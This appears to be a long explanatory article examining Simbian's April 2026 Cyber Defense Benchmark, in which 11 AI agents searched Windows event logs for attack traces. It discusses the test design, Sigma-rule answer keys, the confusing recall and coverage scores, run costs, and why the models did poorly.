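# Simbian's April 2026 test of 11 AI models on cyber defense

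## What Simbian announced in April 2026

The Cyber Defense Benchmark tests whether AI models can find an attacker's traces in logs, the records computers keep of their activity. Simbian, a security company in Mountain View, California, published it in April 2026 and reported that all 11 large language models (LLMs) it tested had failed. LLMs are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Earlier that month, the AI company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that Anthropic kept it from general release. Several press reports discussed Simbian's result alongside that announcement.

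Ambuj Kumar, Simbian's co-founder and chief executive, said that the company had tested "11 of the best AI models available" and that none "came even close to doing a good job on cyber defence". Kumar added that the same models were "better than most humans" at attacking systems.

Both claims appear in News Mobile's *AI Still Struggles To Defend Against Cyberattacks Despite Advancements*, an undated article on an Indian news site, which credits them only to "reports" and names no interviewer. They probably come from an article that the Indian Express newspaper ran on April 30, 2026. Vision IAS's *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks* (2026), a summary of that article for Indian civil service exam candidates, covers the same findings and Kumar's advice to companies but does not include the quoted words. The exact wording is therefore second-hand, but the substance is more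 reliable because Kumar said nearly the same thing that week to a trade publication for firms that run other companies' security. He said in MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* that models that "excel at offense fail miserably at defense".

The two accounts differ on the comparison with humans. Kumar told MSSP Alert that "Anthropic said Mythos does better than most humans on cyberattacks". In News Mobile's version, the comparison covers the 11 models Simbian tested. No source names Mythos as one of them. Kumar's claim about defense rests on Simbian's own measurements, but the benchmark has no attack tasks, so the claim about attack must rest on someone else's measurements.

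### The job the test imitates

A security operations center, or SOC, is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and investigates them. If a bank employee's account signs in from Toronto and then from Singapore twenty minutes later, someone in the bank's SOC has to work out whether a thief has the password.

The evidence for such decisions is mostly in event logs. A Windows computer writes a timestamped line when someone signs in or a program starts, and a large company collects these lines from thousands of machines. They are like an office building's door-entry records, where each line is dull and a burglar with a stolen badge looks like any other employee. According to Jacobs (2026) in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, Simbian used two kinds of Windows log, the Security log that Windows keeps itself and the log from Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that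 records activity in more detail.

Much of a SOC's work begins when security software raises an alert about something odd and an analyst checks whether it matters. Simbian tested threat hunting, in which the analyst has no alert to start from and searches the logs for an intruder who may not be there. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), an earlier test of AI for "blue teams" (defenders), uses the term more broadly, covering 30 tasks that range from working out who is behind an attack to responding to it.

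MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalog of how real attackers behave, kept by the American nonprofit MITRE. Its broadest categories are tactics, which are the goals an attacker pursues, such as stealing credentials or collecting data to take. In a burglary, getting into the house would be a tactic, and picking the lock or breaking a window would be techniques, or ways of achieving it. The catalog lets Simbian say which parts of an attack a model noticed and which it missed.

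An LLM on its own only produces text. An AI agent is an LLM connected to software that lets it act, so it can book a flight, for example, as well as explain how to find one. Simbian ran its models as agents in a ReAct loop (short for "reason and act"), which is about the simplest agent design there is. The model reasons about what to do, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, reports Simbian's view that this setup is closer to live security work than a list of set questions. Commercial products usually surround the model with much more software, called a harness, which supplies tools, background information and checks.

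### The company and its paper

Simbian sells such software. Its AI agents do SOC work, threat hunting and penetration testing, which means attacking a customer's systems with permission to find weaknesses. The agents share a store of information about the customer. According to Pulse 2.0's *Simbian*, an interview with Kumar, the chief executive was a lead engineer at the chipmaker NVIDIA and then founded a startup in confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it.

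Three people at Simbian, Alankrit Chona, Igor Kozlov and Kumar, also wrote the research paper, *Cyber Defense Benchmark*. They posted the first version to the preprint server arXiv on April 21, 2026, and revised versions on April 22 and 23. The abstract of the April 22 version (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) reports on five models and concludes that all of them "fail dramatically". A note on the April 23 version mentions an updated leaderboard with newer models.

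On April 28, Simbian publicly gave the number of models tested as 11. In a press release that day, it announced both the benchmark and a new Simbian Research Lab, which it credited with developing the test. A blog post followed the same day, titled "The Cyber Defense Benchmark: Why Every Frontier LLM Failed" ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models), and the company scheduled a webinar for April 29. According to the release, the best model detected an average of 46% of attack evidence per tactic. That is far higher than the share of malicious events the models flagged, which was below 5% even for the best.

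Kumar also used the release to make a commercial argument. He said that LLMs need a sophisticated harness and that Simbian had reached 95% accuracy for customers by "following some of these techniques". Simbian had reported more encouraging results in June 2025, when it published the AI SOC LLM Leaderboard, a test in which models investigated alerts inside the company's own framework. SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard* reports that every model completed between 61% and 67% of the tasks. The two tests posed different problems, so the numbers do not show that models got worse. But both results help Simbian sell harnesses, because models did well in the test that used its software and poorly in the one that did not.

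That interest is a reason to examine the method closely, but it does not by itself suggest that the result is wrong. Chona and colleagues offer the complete benchmark and the records of the models' hunts on request, so outsiders who want to check the work have to go through the company.

### How the news spread

Press coverage began within hours. Jacobs's article in Security Today appeared on April 28 and Williams's in SecurityBrief on April 29, and both rely on Simbian's material. The trade site TechIntelPro also ran Simbian's release (2026) as an article on April 29. MSSP Alert published an interview with Kumar, and the Indian Express article appeared on April 30.

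None of this coverage includes a second test of the models, so several headlines saying that AI had failed at defense rest on a single finding by Simbian. The one outside expert in the press release, Richard Stiennon of the analyst firm IT-Harvest, praised the benchmark as "difficult to game", and Williams repeats the remark.

Later mentions repeated the finding but added no evidence. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, from the organizers of a security conference, draws on Simbian's own account and puts the test at more than 880 runs. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), an academic review since updated, includes the paper in its passage on threat hunting and repeats its conclusion in a sentence. In June 2026 Simbian based a webinar on the benchmark. The listing by Infosec Conferences (2026) includes "Your SOC needs AI, but standalone LLMs are not the answer"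 among its recurring messages and gives lead generation, the search for possible customers, as one of the event's purposes.

### Which models Simbian tested

Simbian's press release names only two of the 11 models, which it singles out for their results, and identifies the rest by maker. The paper's abstract names five models and MSSP Alert adds two more, for a total of seven.

| Maker | Model | Among the five in the April 22 abstract? |
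|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek 3.2 | No |
| Alibaba | At least one, unnamed | No |
| MiniMax | At least one, unnamed | No |

The last four makers are Chinese companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At least two of the four models not yet named come from Alibaba and MiniMax, and the other two could come from any of the seven makers.

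"Best AI models available" overstates the strength of some models on this list. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and superseded it with GPT-5.2 that December. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, another security company's benchmark, uses GPT-5.2 as its OpenAI model. By May 22, 2026, less than a month after Simbian's announcement, the University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026) included an engineer's assessment of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that the article presents as a step beyond GPT-5.4. It is also hard to see Gemini 3 Flash as one of Google's best models, because it is the cheap, fast one in its family. A run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly 100 times as much as one with Gemini 3 Flash.

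Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos Preview, was missing too, because Anthropic had limited it to selected companies and researchers so that they could strengthen their defenses first. *The Making of a Mythos*, a brief from the Indian defense institute IDSA, describes the members of this program, Project Glasswing, as large technology companies and financial institutions. Mythos was far ahead of the models on sale, at least in attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* calls it "a big jump in AI's ability to exploit code weaknesses".

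Kumar's phrase is fair if "available" means openly on sale and if one allows for an old OpenAI model. It does not cover the best models that existed in April 2026. The test does not show whether stronger models would have passed, but Opus 4.6 came first, ahead of the newer Opus 4.7, which is a small reason not to assume they would.

The models Simbian tested have quickly become outdated. On December 2, 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* on tests by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. The OpenAI models in those tests were GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

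## What the models were asked to do

In each run of the benchmark, an AI agent searched a database of Windows logs for traces of an attack. To score, it had to submit the exact timestamp of each malicious event, which Simbian calls a flag. The name comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers win points by finding hidden pieces of text. MSSP Alert reports that Simbian told the models to find both the attackers and their tactics, but an agent that described an attack correctly without submitting any timestamps would have found no flags.

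### Where the attacks came from

Simbian used recordings of 106 attack procedures from the Security Datasets, a free online collection kept by a community of security researchers called the Open Threat Research Forge (OTRF). A procedure is one particular way of carrying out a technique, down to the commands the attacker types. The procedures cover 12 of ATT&CK's tactics and 86 of its sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of its techniques.

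In its press release, Simbian calls these recordings "real attack telemetry". Windows computers did produce the logs while someone ran attack commands, but the attacks were simulated, according to an older description of the collection from when it was called the Mordor project. Someone demonstrating a technique usually has less reason to hide than a real intruder, so the traces may be easier to spot than those a careful intruder would leave.

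The recordings also include ordinary events from around the time of each attack, so that people could practice telling the two apart. A user named gammmaaa posted a copy of one recording on a code-sharing site. It comes from a computer named WORKSTATION5 on a network named theshire.local, and it is labeled as an attack that uses a scheduled task, a Windows feature that starts a program at set times. In this example, the first two records show parts of Windows' update system shutting down, and the third is a command that creates a task.

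### How Simbian built each database

Simbian used a program it calls a campaign simulator to combine several recorded procedures into each test scenario, or campaign, and mix them into ordinary log records. Each database held between 75,000 and 135,000 records. The paper's 26 campaigns cover 105 of the 106 procedures, or about four each if none repeats. The same simulator settings always produce the same campaign, so Simbian could give every model the same problem.

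The simulator also shifted the times in the recordings and disguised the names. Jacobs reports that it gave computers random names and IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. Simbian did this to keep models from answering from memory. LLMs learn from public text, and a model trained on the recording from WORKSTATION5 might have memorized when the attacker created the scheduled task. That memory no longer gives the answer once the computer has a different name and the attack happens on a different day.

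However, the simulator cannot disguise everything. The command that creates a scheduled task has to stay mostly the same, or the attack would be a different one. The recordings and labeled copies of them have been public for years. In *The Security Datasets*, Rodriguez and Rodriguez invite people to use the recordings for research and for capture-the-flag contests, whose players often publish their solutions. A model could therefore recognize an unusual command and recall what the attacker did next.

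Some of this knowledge is expertise, since a human analyst also knows the usual commands of well-known hacking tools. Remembering a whole recording would be closer to having seen the exam in advance. Either kind of memory would raise a model's score, so neither can explain why the models did badly. Memory would be a more serious worry if a later model passed.

A newer benchmark, *LEGION* (2026), reduces this risk by not using old recordings. A security expert wrote 74 attack templates, and the software fills in a new victim, new attacker machines and new timings for every run. Simbian's simulator changes much the same details, but models released before the test are unlikely to have seen LEGION's templates.

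### What an agent could do

The agent began with a threat briefing and the database, according to Black Hat MEA. It searched the SQLite database by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. For example, it might look up every program that started on one computer between 2:00 and 2:10. The agent could make up to 50 queries in a run.

An agent could not read a whole database within the 50-query limit. It would have had to read 1,500 to 2,700 records per query, and a single record can fill a long paragraph. Instead, it had to guess what an attacker might have done and search for signs of that.

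Most of what an agent finds in such logs is routine. In the research dataset *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026), 36% of the records from Sysmon, Microsoft's detailed logging tool, show a program starting, 25% show a network connection, and 19% show a change to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Some routine records sound alarming. In the test network of *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021), the most common Windows event reported that someone had read stored credentials, which can happen whenever a person signs in.

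The agent was not told how many malicious events there were, so it had to decide when to stop. Black Hat MEA reports that some models stopped making progress before using all 50 queries because they treated the task as finished. More queries would probably not have helped those models.

Simbian packaged the test in Gymnasium, free software for reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for good results. Developers could therefore also use the campaigns to train models for cyber defense.

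### A small invented hunt

Suppose the briefing warns of a criminal group that emails fake invoices to companies and uses scheduled tasks to keep its access. The database holds 100,000 records from eight computers.

The agent starts by searching for every command that created a scheduled task. The search returns nine rows, eight of them from ordinary software updaters. The ninth is from a computer named PC-14, where someone created a task that runs a script from a temporary folder at every sign-in, which legitimate software seldom does.

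The agent's second query retrieves everything PC-14 recorded in the ten minutes before that. One of the 60 rows shows Microsoft Word starting PowerShell, a Windows tool for running typed commands. Word rarely needs to do that, so the fake invoice probably contained hidden instructions. Twelve seconds later, PowerShell connected to an unfamiliar internet address.

The agent then searches for other computers that connected to the same address and finds that PC-03 did so half an hour later. With its fourth query, it searches for what happened next on PC-03 and finds that a program read the memory of LSASS, the part of Windows that handles sign-ins and can hold users' passwords.

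By now the agent has worked out the whole attack. The attacker got in through an invoice, set up a way to return to PC-14, reached PC-03 and stole passwords. The agent writes this up clearly and submits the two events that seem most important.

| Time | Computer | Event | Did the agent submit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01:40.118 | PC-14 | Word starts PowerShell | No |
| 14:01:52.604 | PC-14 | PowerShell connects to the address | No |
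| 14:02:17.331 | PC-14 | Someone creates the scheduled task | Yes |
| 14:31:05.870 | PC-03 | A program connects to the same address | No |
| 14:33:48.092 | PC-03 | A program reads LSASS memory | Yes |

If all five events count as malicious, the agent has found two of the five flags, or 40%. It saw all five events and interpreted them correctly, but treated the other three as background.

An agent can also miss a flag for more ordinary reasons. It may overlook one row among 60, or attribute the activity to an administrator doing maintenance. It may submit "about 14:02" instead of an exact timestamp. Or it may query how many times each computer contacted the address, which returns counts but no timestamps to submit.

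A SOC manager would be pleased with that write-up because it lists which computers to disconnect and whose passwords to change. But LLMs can also write convincing reports about things that did not happen, and a grader who rewarded convincing reports might reward those. Simbian required timestamps, which made the models point to the evidence. As a result, a low score can mean either that an agent missed an attack or that it found the attack but submitted an incomplete list.

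### Sigma rules as the answer key

Simbian graded the runs automatically against a list of the records that count as malicious. It derived this list from Sigma rules, which are public patterns for recognizing suspicious log events. A simple rule might match any record of the Windows task-scheduling program running with the word "create" in its command.

Companies convert such rules into searches for their SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects an organization's logs in one place and raises alerts. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues call the Sigma collection probably the most widely used set of open-source rules for these systems. Rules can also have tags linking them to ATT&CK, which is useful for a test that reports results by tactic.

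With an answer key made this way, the same submission gets the same grade every time. Some other tests depend more on judgment. In *SecRespond* (2026), agents investigate a hacked cloud computer and write a report, which another AI model grades against a list of points. *ATLASv2* (2024), a set of logs from staged attacks, lists the malicious events in each attack by record number. Record numbers are slightly more reliable than timestamps because a busy computer can write two records at the same instant.

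The main weakness of Sigma rules here is that they judge each record by itself, with "no correlation, thresholding, or sequencing across records", according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how such rules change over time. In the invented hunt, PC-03's connection to the internet looks like thousands of others. It is suspicious only because PC-14 contacted the same address just after Word started PowerShell. Unless a rule listed that address, the connection would probably not be in the answer key, and an agent that recognized it as suspicious would get no credit.

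#### When a rule matches something harmless

*RulePilot* (2025), a paper on using LLMs to write detection rules, gives the example of a Sigma rule that looks for ".zip" in web requests. The rule would match both an employee downloading malware and one downloading holiday photos. If a match like the second were in the answer key, an agent that sensibly ignored the photos would be marked as missing a flag.

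Simbian could limit such errors by applying the rules only to the attack recordings, not to the ordinary records around them. Some errors would remain, because the recordings also contain harmless events.

The people who maintain Sigma spend much of their effort on false alarms. Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) found in *Credible Threat Detection?* that the maintainers keep adjusting rules in response to users' complaints, but that testing is informal and some contributors are inexperienced. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) found that about a third of the rules it examined go back and forth between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms. The right answers in Simbian's test may therefore depend slightly on when the company copied the rules.

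#### When a rule misses something malicious

Uetz and Herzog's team tried to evade 292 Sigma rules, all for Windows records of programs starting, by rewriting commands to do the same thing without matching the rules. This worked completely for 110 rules (38%) and partly for another 19 (7%). The change was often tiny. For example, one rule matched the download program curl with the option "-O", so the researchers typed the option's long name, "--remote-name", instead.

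An attacker can also reach the same goal by another route. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid 2026* (2026) gives the example of a scheduled task, which someone can create with PowerShell, with a typed command or by editing the registry directly. Each route leaves different records, and a company may have rules for only some of the routes. The paper proposes counting how many known routes the rules detect, so rules that detect two of eight would score 2/8.

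These blind spots probably matter less in Simbian's test than in a real network. The researchers deliberately evaded 38% of the rules, whereas the OTRF recordings show people demonstrating known techniques, and the project aims to link those recordings to Sigma rules. The same researchers found that 12 of the 292 rules, about 4%, were broken, meaning they failed to detect what they were written to detect. That share may be a better guide to how many rules would fail in Simbian's test. The study used rules from February 2021, and the Sigma community has since fixed or removed some of the broken ones.

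A malicious event that the scoring misses could raise or lower a model's flag recall, the share of all malicious events that it correctly flags. The model gets no credit for submitting that event, but the event is not counted in the total either.

#### When a rule matches hundreds of records

Some attacks leave far more records than others. Guessing passwords may cause hundreds of failed sign-ins, while creating a scheduled task may leave just one or two records. If each matching record counts as a separate flag, the attacks that leave the most records largely determine the score.

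In a hypothetical campaign, three procedures leave 2, 3 and 5 malicious records, and a fourth, password guessing, leaves 190. An agent that finds every record of the first three has uncovered most of the attack but scores only 5% (10 of 200 records), while an agent that finds only the password guessing scores 95%. A human analyst would report the 190 failed sign-ins as one finding, with a start time, an end time and a count. An agent that did the same would lose credit for nearly all 190 records, even though its report would be more useful than a list of timestamps.

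#### What the rules leave for a hunter to find

If the answer key follows the rules closely, a simple program that ran the same rules over the database would find nearly every flag without AI, though it might also submit many harmless records. SIEM systems run such rules continuously, and companies hire threat hunters largely to find intruders the rules have missed. Simbian's test can show whether a model, starting from nothing, finds what good rules would detect, but it gives little credit for finding more.

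### How this compares with work in a SOC

Much of the task is realistic. Analysts search Windows logs with queries without knowing how many malicious events there are, and ordinary maintenance can look like an intruder exploring the network. Black Hat MEA adds that one clue may make sense only alongside another that comes 40,000 events later. Kumar told MSSP Alert that defenders have "partial trails of the attacker at best", which fairly describes what the agents had.

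In some ways the test is easier than the real job. Every campaign contains an attack, whereas a real hunter often searches for days and finds no attacker. The databases are also small. Uetz and colleagues tested their detection software on logs from a company with more than 50,000 users, with about 145,000 harmless events for each malicious one. Simbian's largest databases would have about 34,000 records per malicious record, even if each of the roughly four procedures in a campaign left only one.

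It is harder in other ways. The agents had no alerts to start from, while many tests of AI defenders supply a starting point. In SecRespond, agents get alerts and scan results from a security product. In Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, which SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reviews, agents also search logs with SQL, but they answer set questions about an incident, so they know from the question that something happened and roughly what to look for.

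The agents also had only Windows logs, which may show what an attacker did on a computer but not how the attacker got there. An analyst who suspected a fake invoice would look for the email, and one who suspected a stolen password would check the company's cloud accounts. LEGION includes emails, network traffic and cloud records as well as sign-ins and programs.

The agents also lacked knowledge of the organization. Experienced hunters spend a lot of time learning what is normal on a particular network, such as that the backup server copies thousands of files every night or that one engineer often runs odd scripts. The agents had never seen these networks, and the random computer names removed clues that a real name such as "backup-02" would have given. A harness would usually supply some of this background.

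The agents in Simbian's test also couldn't ask anyone questions and had to rely on the logs. When a SOC analyst sees an accountant's computer running PowerShell at midnight, phoning the accountant may be the quickest way to find out why.

Finally, the agents did not respond to the attacks they found. SecurityInfoWatch's account of Simbian's 2025 leaderboard lists judging how serious an attack is, writing clear reports and deciding on a response among the skills needed to investigate alerts. The flags measure none of these. In the invented hunt, a human analyst would have wanted to disconnect PC-03 from the network as soon as the fourth query came back, well before listing timestamps.

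## How the models scored and what counted as failing

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 11 models, but accounts of the test give three different percentages for its score. Two, 3.8% and 4.49%, are flag recall, the share of malicious events the model correctly flagged. The third, 46%, is what Simbian calls coverage, the average share of attack evidence the model detected per ATT&CK tactic.

| Figure for Opus 4.6 | Measure | Where it appears |
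|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | Flag recall | Chona and colleagues, abstract of April 22 |
| 4.49% | Flag recall | Kumar in MSSP Alert; Black Hat MEA |
| 46% | Coverage | Simbian, press release of April 28 |

No source explains the small gap between 3.8% and 4.49%. Kumar gave the higher figure about a week after the abstract appeared, so it may include extra runs, which could change the score because an LLM seldom does exactly the same thing twice. Black Hat MEA gave a total of more than 880 runs, which is about 80 per model, or roughly three for each of the paper's 26 campaigns.

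Vision IAS mentions a campaign with 159 malicious events. In a campaign of that size, 3.8% is about six flags and 4.49% is about seven. In databases of the size Simbian used, 159 malicious events would be one for every 470 to 850 records.

The 46% figure has caused more confusion. MSSP Alert reports that Opus 4.6 averaged "46% success" when it needed 50% to pass, and later in the article quotes Kumar saying that the best model scored only 4.49%. It does not mention that these are different measures. Readers will think the best model either nearly passed or found almost nothing, depending on which figure they remember.

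### How 4% and 46% could both be right

The paper's abstract, the press release and the news reports do not give a formula for coverage. Both measures may count flags but average them differently.

Suppose a test has 1,000 malicious events across two tactics. Credential access (stealing passwords and other credentials) has 980, mostly failed sign-ins from someone guessing passwords. Persistence (keeping access to a computer) has the other 20.

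| | Malicious events | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 980 | 30 | 3.1% |
| Persistence | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| All events pooled | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
| Average of the two tactics | | | 46.5% |

The pooled figure is low because the failed sign-ins outnumber everything else, while the average is high because it counts each tactic equally, however few events it has. The average would matter more to a company that fears missing a whole kind of attacker behavior, and the pooled figure to one that needs a full list of what the attacker did.

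The scores for individual tactics complicate this explanation. Jacobs reports that Opus 4.6 scored 63% on its strongest tactic, Resource Development, and 25% on Collection, yet it flagged only about 4% of all events. If each event belongs to one tactic, the share it flagged overall cannot be lower than its score on its weakest tactic. Some other tactic would therefore have to have a much lower score than Collection and contain most of the events.

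There is a way around this if Simbian calculated the scores separately for each campaign. Suppose that in one campaign a model misses all 99 credential access events and flags the only persistence event. In a second campaign, it misses all 99 persistence events and flags the only credential access event. Its flag recall is 1% in both campaigns, but each tactic scores 100% in one campaign and 0% in the other, for an average of 50%. Simbian's campaigns had only about four attack procedures each, so many tactics may have had just a few events in a given campaign.

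### Evidence the agent saw but did not flag

Coverage might instead include evidence that appeared in an agent's search results, even if the agent never submitted it. In that case, Opus 4.6 found nearly half of the evidence in an average tactic but didn't submit most of what it found. That would be more hopeful for defenders, because it is probably easier to get an agent to report what it has already found than to find more.

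One reported case seems to fit this reading. Vision IAS gives three reasons the models did badly, one of which is that they spotted suspicious activity but did not act on it. Its example is that Opus 4.6 "flagged 113 out of 159 malicious events".

The example is strange as worded, because it would mean 71% recall, almost 16 times the model's average, and that the model did act on most of the malicious events. It makes sense if "flagged" loosely means "saw", so that 113 malicious records appeared in the agent's search results and it submitted only a few.

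The literal reading is still possible, because a single run with 71% recall out of about 80 would raise the average by less than one percentage point. But "flagged" more likely means "noticed", since Vision IAS was condensing a newspaper article and could easily have used the word loosely. That meaning would imply that Simbian tracked which malicious events an agent had seen.

Even so, one case does not establish how Simbian calculated the 46%. Chona and colleagues state their pass mark as "recall" on each tactic, and recall normally counts only what a system reports, which favors the explanation based on averaging. The full records of the hunts should show which explanation is right, since they would include what each search returned and what the agent submitted.

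### The pass mark

To pass, a model needed at least 50% recall on every ATT&CK tactic, though Black Hat MEA gives the threshold as more than 50%. Chona and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 reached the threshold on 5 of 13 tactics and that the other four models in their abstract did not reach it on any.

The abstract also gives the number of tactics in the attack recordings as 12 and does not explain the thirteenth. That tactic could come from the Sigma rules behind the answer key, which have their own tactic labels.

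A low score on a single tactic is enough to fail a model. A model that scored 95% on 12 tactics and 45% on the last would fail despite averaging 91%. A model that scored exactly 50% on all 13 would pass, despite missing half of the evidence.

Simbian chose the 50% passing mark. Chona and colleagues call it the minimum for using a model in a SOC without supervision, but the abstract gives no evidence for choosing it over, say, 30% or 80%. The right mark depends on what the SOC needs. A single flag can be enough to stop an intruder if it leads an analyst to the right computer in time. But a SOC that finds 80% of the evidence might still miss the hidden account that lets the attacker back in the next week.

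A model can score low because it missed attacks or because it listed only some of an attack's events. The abstract and the press release do not report how often a model flagged at least one event from each attack, which would help distinguish the two cases.

Working without supervision is also a demanding standard. Many companies would have an analyst check an agent's findings, and a model that fails Simbian's test could still save that analyst time. Black Hat MEA compares the models to a bright intern with a short attention span, who is useful but shouldn't be left alone with a case.

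Simbian judged models more generously in 2025. After models working inside its own framework completed 61% to 67% of their tasks, it said LLMs were more capable than people commonly believed.

### Whether any model came close

News Mobile quotes Kumar as saying that none of the models "came even close to doing a good job". He is clearly right about flag recall. Opus 4.6 would have had to flag about 11 times as many events to reach 50% recall, and none of the five models covered in the abstract found every flag in any run.

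He is also right about the pass mark for most of the models with published results. Four of the five models in the abstract did not reach 50% on any tactic. GPT-5's coverage was 17%, about a third of the average it would need to pass.

The claim is weaker for Opus 4.6. If its 46% is a plain average of the 13 tactics, and it scored between 50% and 63% on the five it passed, then it averaged between 35% and 42% on the eight it failed. Collection lowered that average. On the other seven, it averaged between 37% and 44%, so it was probably within 15 points of passing several of them.

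This also makes one line of the press release doubtful. Simbian wrote that every model "effectively missed entire attack categories". With an average of 46%, Opus 4.6 could hardly have scored zero on more than one tactic. Simbian may have meant that the model fell below the pass mark on whole categories, which is true but sounds much worse. (The calculation combines the abstract's count of tactics with scores published six days later, so it is approximate.)

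### No score for humans

The abstract, the press release and the press coverage do not mention any person taking the test, so it is hard to judge how bad 4.49% is. A skilled analyst might flag 60% of the events, in which case the models are far behind. But an analyst limited to 50 searches of an unfamiliar network might also flag only 6%, especially if nobody explained that each of 190 failed sign-ins needed its own timestamp. That would suggest a problem with the test.

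Simbian's results do not show how the models compare with human analysts. Simbian could find out by giving analysts the same databases, briefing and search limit. Anthropic made a similar comparison in another area of security during 2025, when it entered Claude in cybersecurity competitions designed mainly for people. It reports that Claude often placed in the top 25% but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

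Kumar compares the models with people when he says they are better than most humans at attacking, but with a mark his company chose when he says they fail at defense. Both statements could be true even if the models were also better than most humans at threat hunting, because most humans might fail the test too. To show that models are worse at defense than at attack, Simbian would need to compare them with people at both, or use some other common scale.

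### Whether wrong flags cost anything

Recall does not count false alarms, so an agent that submitted the timestamp of every record in the database would have 100% recall and pass Simbian's test, unless some rule prevented it. That agent would be useless to a SOC, because the SOC would still have all 100,000 records to search.

The abstract, press release and press coverage do not mention a penalty for flagging harmless events. Simbian modeled its scoring on capture-the-flag contests, which often do not penalize wrong guesses. If this test did not either, the low scores look even worse, because the models could have submitted anything that seemed faintly suspicious. But the models may have left out doubtful events if there was a penalty, and the scores would then partly measure caution.

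Other tests do count false alarms. *HIDBench* (2026) tests how well LLMs detect intrusions from records of activity on individual computers. It reports precision (the share of a model's alarms that are correct) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless items that the model marks as malicious). On three datasets from DARPA, the US military's research agency, Opus 4.6 had precision of 69%, 86% and 100%. Its highest false positive rate was 0.04%.

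Attacks are so rare in logs that even a false alarm rate of 0.04% can produce more false alarms than correct flags. In a database of 100,000 records, that rate would produce about 40 false alarms. If an agent also made seven correct flags, as Opus 4.6 might in a campaign with 159 malicious events, only about one flag in seven would be right. Nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 did this badly in Simbian's test, but its flag recall would be the same if it had, because false alarms don't affect that score.

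Counting both kinds of error requires reliable labels for both attacks and harmless activity. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) describes 51 scenarios that contain both, with labels the researchers checked by hand. Simbian's answer key could support the same kind of count, since any record not listed as malicious counts as harmless in the test.

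### What each run cost

Black Hat MEA gives the average cost of a run for three models. The last column below divides that cost by flag recall.

| Model | Coverage | Flag recall | Cost per run | Cost per percentage point of flag recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 4.49% | $17.98 | $4.00 |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 2.24% | $1.07 | $0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not given | 1.44% | $0.19 | $0.13 |

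Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5 costs an extra 88 cents a run, or $1.10 for each additional percentage point of flag recall. Moving from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 costs an extra $16.91 a run, or about $7.50 per point. Opus 4.6 looks like better value on coverage, where the same $16.91 buys 29 points at 58 cents each.

If a company ran a cheap model several times, the later runs would probably add much less than the first, because the model is likely to find the same obvious events each time. Three runs of Gemini 3 Flash cost 57 cents, but they would together flag 4.3%, almost as many as Opus 4.6, only if each run found different events.

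Even $18 is not much for a single hunt if it works, but the cost matters more for constant monitoring. One run an hour for a year would cost about $157,500 with Opus 4.6 and about $1,700 with Gemini 3 Flash. A large company also produces far more logs than one of Simbian's databases holds.

Defense work can be much cheaper when the task is narrower. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on guided investigation, in which an agent answers set questions about an incident already known to have happened. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points, at about 31 cents per percentage point. Percentage points in the two tests aren't equivalent, because answering a question about a known attack is easier than finding an unknown one. Still, the comparison suggests that Opus 4.6's flags cost so much in large part because it found so few.

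A higher spending limit did not always help much in that study either. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the limit for the model DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

### Why the agents did badly

Jacobs reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro leveled off at around 2% of flags, often because the agent stopped too soon, treating the investigation as finished. This is an easy mistake when a test mixes several attack procedures into one campaign. An agent that has traced a fake invoice to a stolen password has a complete account of one procedure, and nothing in the logs shows that there are three others to find. Stopping early also makes a run cheaper, which may partly explain GPT-5's low cost.

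A short hunt is not necessarily bad, though. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 scored 88.4% with 309 tool calls across all the questions, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored 73.0%. The agent has to recognize when it has finished, which is harder in an open hunt than when answering a question.

The size of the databases, which Vision IAS also blames, is probably only part of the problem, because a single SQL query can search all 100,000 records at once. An agent that never searches for a program that copies files into an archive will miss it in a database of any size.

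Failing to act on suspicious activity may have been the most damaging problem in some runs. If Opus 4.6 did see 113 of 159 malicious events in one campaign, it could have reached 71% recall by submitting all of them. An agent might not submit an event because it classifies the event as harmless, reports only the most important events, or loses track of earlier results as the hunt goes on. Each cause would need a different fix.

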